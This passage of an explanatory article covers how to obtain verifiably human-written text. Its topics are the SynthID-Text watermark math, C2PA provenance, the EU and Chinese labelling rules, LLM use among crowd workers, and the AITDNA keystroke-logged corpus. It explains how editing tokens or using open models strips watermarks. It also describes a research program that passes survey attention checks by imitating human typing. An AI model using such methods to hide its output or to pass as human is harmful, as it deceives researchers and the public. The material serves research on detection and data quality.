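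How quickly an archive loses its value depends on what it is used for. A list of irregular verbs from 2019 is still accurate. A detector for student essays goes out of date faster, as the drift in the language of scientific abstracts between 2010 and 2020 suggests, and a model trained only on text from before 2022 would have no information about Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In many small languages, the archive was never purely human because it already contained machine-translated text.

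The date also has to come from the archive. A site owner can put "12 March 2019" on an article that a chatbot wrote last week, or have a chatbot revise an article published in 2019. A copy that Common Crawl captured in 2019 rules out both.

### How a statistical watermark works

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words that readers can't see but a program with the right key can detect. Google tried one on its translations in 2011. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, Google's current version for chatbots.

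Suppose a model continuing "The boiler is" gives "old" a probability of 0.6, "broken" 0.3 and "cold" 0.1. Without the watermark, the program draws one word according to these probabilities. With it, a formula uses a secret key and the last four tokens to assign every possible next word a 0 or a 1, in a way that looks random. The program then draws two words from the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher number, or either one if they tie. If it draws "old", which has a 0, and "broken", which has a 1, it writes "broken".

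Averaged over all keys, this doesn't change how often the model uses a word. Each of the two drawn words is equally likely to get the higher number and win, so "old" still comes out 60 percent of the time. Dathathri and colleagues tested the system on nearly 20 million replies from Google's Gemini chatbot, and users rated marked and unmarked replies about equally.

But the chosen words now have more ones than chance would give. Two different words have a 3 in 4 chance that at least one of them has a 1. If the program draws the same word twice, the chance is only 1 in 2. With c for the probability of drawing the same word twice:

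share of ones = 3/4 − c/4

In the example, c is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.46, so 63.5 percent of the chosen words have a 1. If every choice in a text were like this one, 200 tokens would contain about 127 ones, compared with 100 in unmarked text. Unmarked text reaches 127 about one time in 10,000.

SynthID-Text strengthens the signal by running a knockout tournament with many rounds, usually 30, each with its own zeros and ones. The weaknesses are easier to see with one round:

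| Text of 200 tokens | Expected ones |
|---|---|
| Unmarked | 100 |
| Marked, choices as in the example | 127 |
| Marked, then every tenth token changed | 113.5 |
| Marked, one word with a probability of 0.95 at every point | 105 |

Changing a token destroys the signal there and in the next four tokens, because the formula for those four used the original token. An editor who changes every tenth token therefore removes half of the signal. In the last row, the model had hardly any choice of words, so the program had little room to add a mark. This is often true of recipes, legal phrases and short factual answers. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can also leave the watermark out.

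### Signed origin records

C2PA is an industry standard for recording where a file comes from. The program that creates a file attaches a record of which tool made it and when, along with a fingerprint, a short string calculated from the content. The maker signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes a single letter of the content, the fingerprint no longer matches.

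A valid record is therefore much stronger evidence than a count of ones. But the record is separate from the text, so it is lost when someone copies three paragraphs from a chatbot into a website. The watermark is copied too, because it is in the words themselves. Google supports both methods, as Massin (2026) explains in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*.

A newspaper could also digitally sign its articles. Readers would then know that it published those exact words on a given date. The signature wouldn't prove that journalists wrote them, but a developer might trust the newspaper's promise that they did.

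### Marking rules in the European Union and China

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide text generators to mark the output in a form that software can read and to give people a way to detect the mark. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market by 2 August, so it now covers both.

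The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, written by independent experts, is a voluntary code that explains how companies can comply with the law. About 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to the Commission. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those that signed the part on marking. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law and show that its own method is adequate.

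The final code generally calls for more than one kind of mark, but the law firm Freshfields notes an exception for free-form text, which can't carry metadata. Such text needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Many product descriptions and online comments are shorter than that.

The law also leaves out several kinds of text that matter for a human reference. The European Commission's guidelines (2026) exempt AI translations, grammar correction, light polishing, computer code and very short outputs such as image captions. Summaries need a mark, and so do rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning. These choices make sense for a law against deception, since a faithful translation doesn't mislead readers about what the author meant. But the law doesn't help developers who collect text in small languages identify machine translation,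 the kind of synthetic text that has done the most damage in those languages.

Visible labels have a similar gap. Publishers have to label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A news site that has an editor check its chatbot articles can therefore publish them without a label.

China's rules took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content require a visible label on much chatbot text and a hidden one in the metadata of files, and encourage but don't require watermarks in the content itself. Online platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label. If they find none but see other traces of AI, they must tell readers that the content is suspected to be synthetic. Users can ask a provider for output without the visible label, and the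 provider must then keep a record for at least six months. As with C2PA, text pasted into a new page loses the hidden label, so platforms must rely largely on what users declare and on how well their own detectors work.

### Why a missing mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text

Suppose 25 of every 100 pages are synthetic and 60 percent of those carry a mark that a developer can read. The developer removes 15 pages and keeps 85, of which 10 are still synthetic, or 11.8 percent. If p is the synthetic share of all pages and m is the share of synthetic pages with a readable mark, then:

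synthetic share of unmarked pages = p × (1 − m) / (1 − p × m)

| Synthetic pages with a readable mark | Synthetic share of the unmarked pages |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 60% | 11.8% |
| 90% | 3.2% |
| 99% | 0.3% |

The 60 percent figure is invented, and the real one for the current web is probably far lower. The estimate by Visokay and colleagues that 24 percent of pages contained synthetic text is for August 2026, when the European duty had only just begun and did not yet cover older systems. Most of that text will never get a mark. Even if every provider complied perfectly from now on, marks could identify only newly published synthetic text, and only where nobody has edited it heavily, translated it or generated it with an unmarked open model.

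A developer also has to be able to detect the marks. According to PLMJ, another law firm, the code restricts access to watermark detection in free-form text to specialists, because such detection is less reliable than other methods. A company building a training corpus might not count as a specialist. The European Commission wants a shared detection standard but lets each provider use its own tool until that standard exists. Until then, the developer might have to run every page through 20 tools. If each tool wrongly found a mark in 0.1 percent of unmarked pages, and the errors fell on different pages, the developer would discard about 2 percent of the human pages.

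Marks are more useful when combined with an ordinary detector. In the example, removing the marked pages and then filtering with Open Pangram would leave a synthetic share of 3.7 percent, compared with 8.8 percent for the detector alone. This assumes that the detector catches unmarked pages as easily as marked ones, which is optimistic because heavy editing can remove a watermark and also make a text harder to detect.

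### Crowd workers and survey respondents

Researchers have long bought small amounts of writing from people who do short online tasks for pay. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) tested whether these workers still do the writing themselves. They asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts of medical papers, recorded whether they pasted text in, and trained a classifier to recognise chatbot summaries of the same abstracts. They estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model.

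The study included only a few dozen workers, and summarising is a task that chatbots do well and people find tedious, so the figure doesn't apply to all paid writing. But a larger follow-up by several of the same researchers, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, found a similar rate of about 30 percent when workers got no instructions about using a model. Asking them not to use one, and making it harder to do so, for example by blocking copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. However, workers who were asked not to use a model wrote summaries with fewer of the important keywords.

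The remaining 15 percent is more than the 11.8 percent left among unmarked pages in the example above, and it would ruin the sample for many purposes. Suppose a developer tests a detector on 1,000 such summaries, believing that people wrote them all. If the detector catches 90 percent of synthetic text and never flags human text, it flags 135 of the 150 synthetic ones. The developer would record a false-positive rate of 13.5 percent when the true rate is zero.

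Surveys have the same problem with questions that people answer in their own words. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) asked participants on a popular research platform whether they had used a language model to answer such questions, and 34 percent said they had. The share of answers written with a model may be different, and some participants may not have admitted using one. To compare model answers with human ones, the researchers had to go back to archived answers from three studies done before ChatGPT. The model answers were more alike and more positive, especially about social groups.

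Some survey respondents may be programs. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built one that takes surveys by itself and passed 99.8 percent of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless or automated answers. It types its answers one key at a time, with plausible errors and corrections, so blocking copy and paste would not stop it. The experiment did not measure how many real respondents use such programs.

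### AITDNA: recording how a text came about

Researchers can also record the writing process. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, did this for AITDNA, a collection of texts by 99 people. Participants wrote in an online editor that logged every insertion and deletion, with a researcher present, in person or on a call, to give instructions. Each participant wrote up to four texts of around 400 words in about 90 minutes. The editor's built-in language model was off for the first text. For any later texts, participants could ask the model to continue or revise a passage, then accept or reject the result.

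The log marks each token as human, model-written or mixed, as when the model corrected a word that a person had typed. It also keeps the request behind each of the model's contributions. Researchers can then decide afterwards what should count as synthetic. For example, a text in which the model wrote 30 percent of the tokens would count as synthetic if the limit were a tenth, but as human if it were half.

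When Dycke and colleagues tested detectors, they called a text synthetic if the model had written at least half of it. By that definition, Pangram wrongly flagged 15.5 percent of the remaining texts, although other tests found almost no false positives. The results are compatible, because the model had partly written many of the remaining texts, and the team counted Pangram's "mixed" verdict as a flag. The team could not have found this explanation with an ordinary collection, which has only one label per text.

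To catch text from outside the editor, the team discarded every text into which someone had pasted more than 60 characters from elsewhere. This removed 90 of 452 texts, including some that the team said were probably fine. A participant who read a chatbot's answer on another screen and typed it in would still have passed, because the log doesn't record what happens outside the editor. Some of this copying might be detectable in the log, since people who compose a text usually go back and change things, but Westwood's program can imitate those changes too. A researcher in the same room is probably a better safeguard than any rule about pasting.

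Of the 362 remaining texts, people wrote 95 without the model, or about 44,000 words at the collection's average length. Most participants contributed only one unaided text, so the team could not carry out its plan to test whether a text matches its author's other writing. Dycke and colleagues also point out that people write differently in an experiment, and that their editor lacked the chat window through which most people use a language model.

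### Scale, recency, cost and certainty

At $15 an hour, a person who writes 1,000 words an hour, a little less than AITDNA's participants managed with help, would produce a million words for $15,000 and a billion for $15 million, before any supervision. Writing as much text as Olmo 3's training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens would cost about $66 billion, so no developer will replace the web this way. But a test set of 1,000 essays of 400 words each would cost $6,000 and could be used to measure a false-positive rate of 1 percent to within about 0.6 percentage points.

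| | Scale | Recency | Cost | Certainty that people wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archives from before 2022 | Trillions of words in English, far less in small languages | Ends in 2021 | Low | High in English, lower where machine translation was common |
| New pages without a mark | Most of the web | Current | Low, if the developer can read the marks | Low |
| Paid writers without supervision | Millions of words | Current | About $15 per 1,000 words | Low to moderate |
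| Paid writers under supervision | Thousands to millions of words | Current | Higher | High, if someone is in the room |

For pretraining, where some synthetic text seems to do little harm, a developer can combine old archives with recent pages and remove those marked as model output. Setting a detector's threshold or studying how people write now requires much less text but far more certainty that people wrote it. Supervised writing suits both uses, since the small amount needed offsets its high cost per word.

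A few thousand supervised texts could also help make up for the missing control crawls by showing whether detectors wrongly flag more human writing now than in 2021. Open Pangram's false-positive rate was much higher on web pages than on benchmark texts, so supervised essays would be poor evidence of how often detectors wrongly flag small-business websites. A researcher would also have to pay people to write sales pages and company news, and publish them through the site builders that small businesses use.
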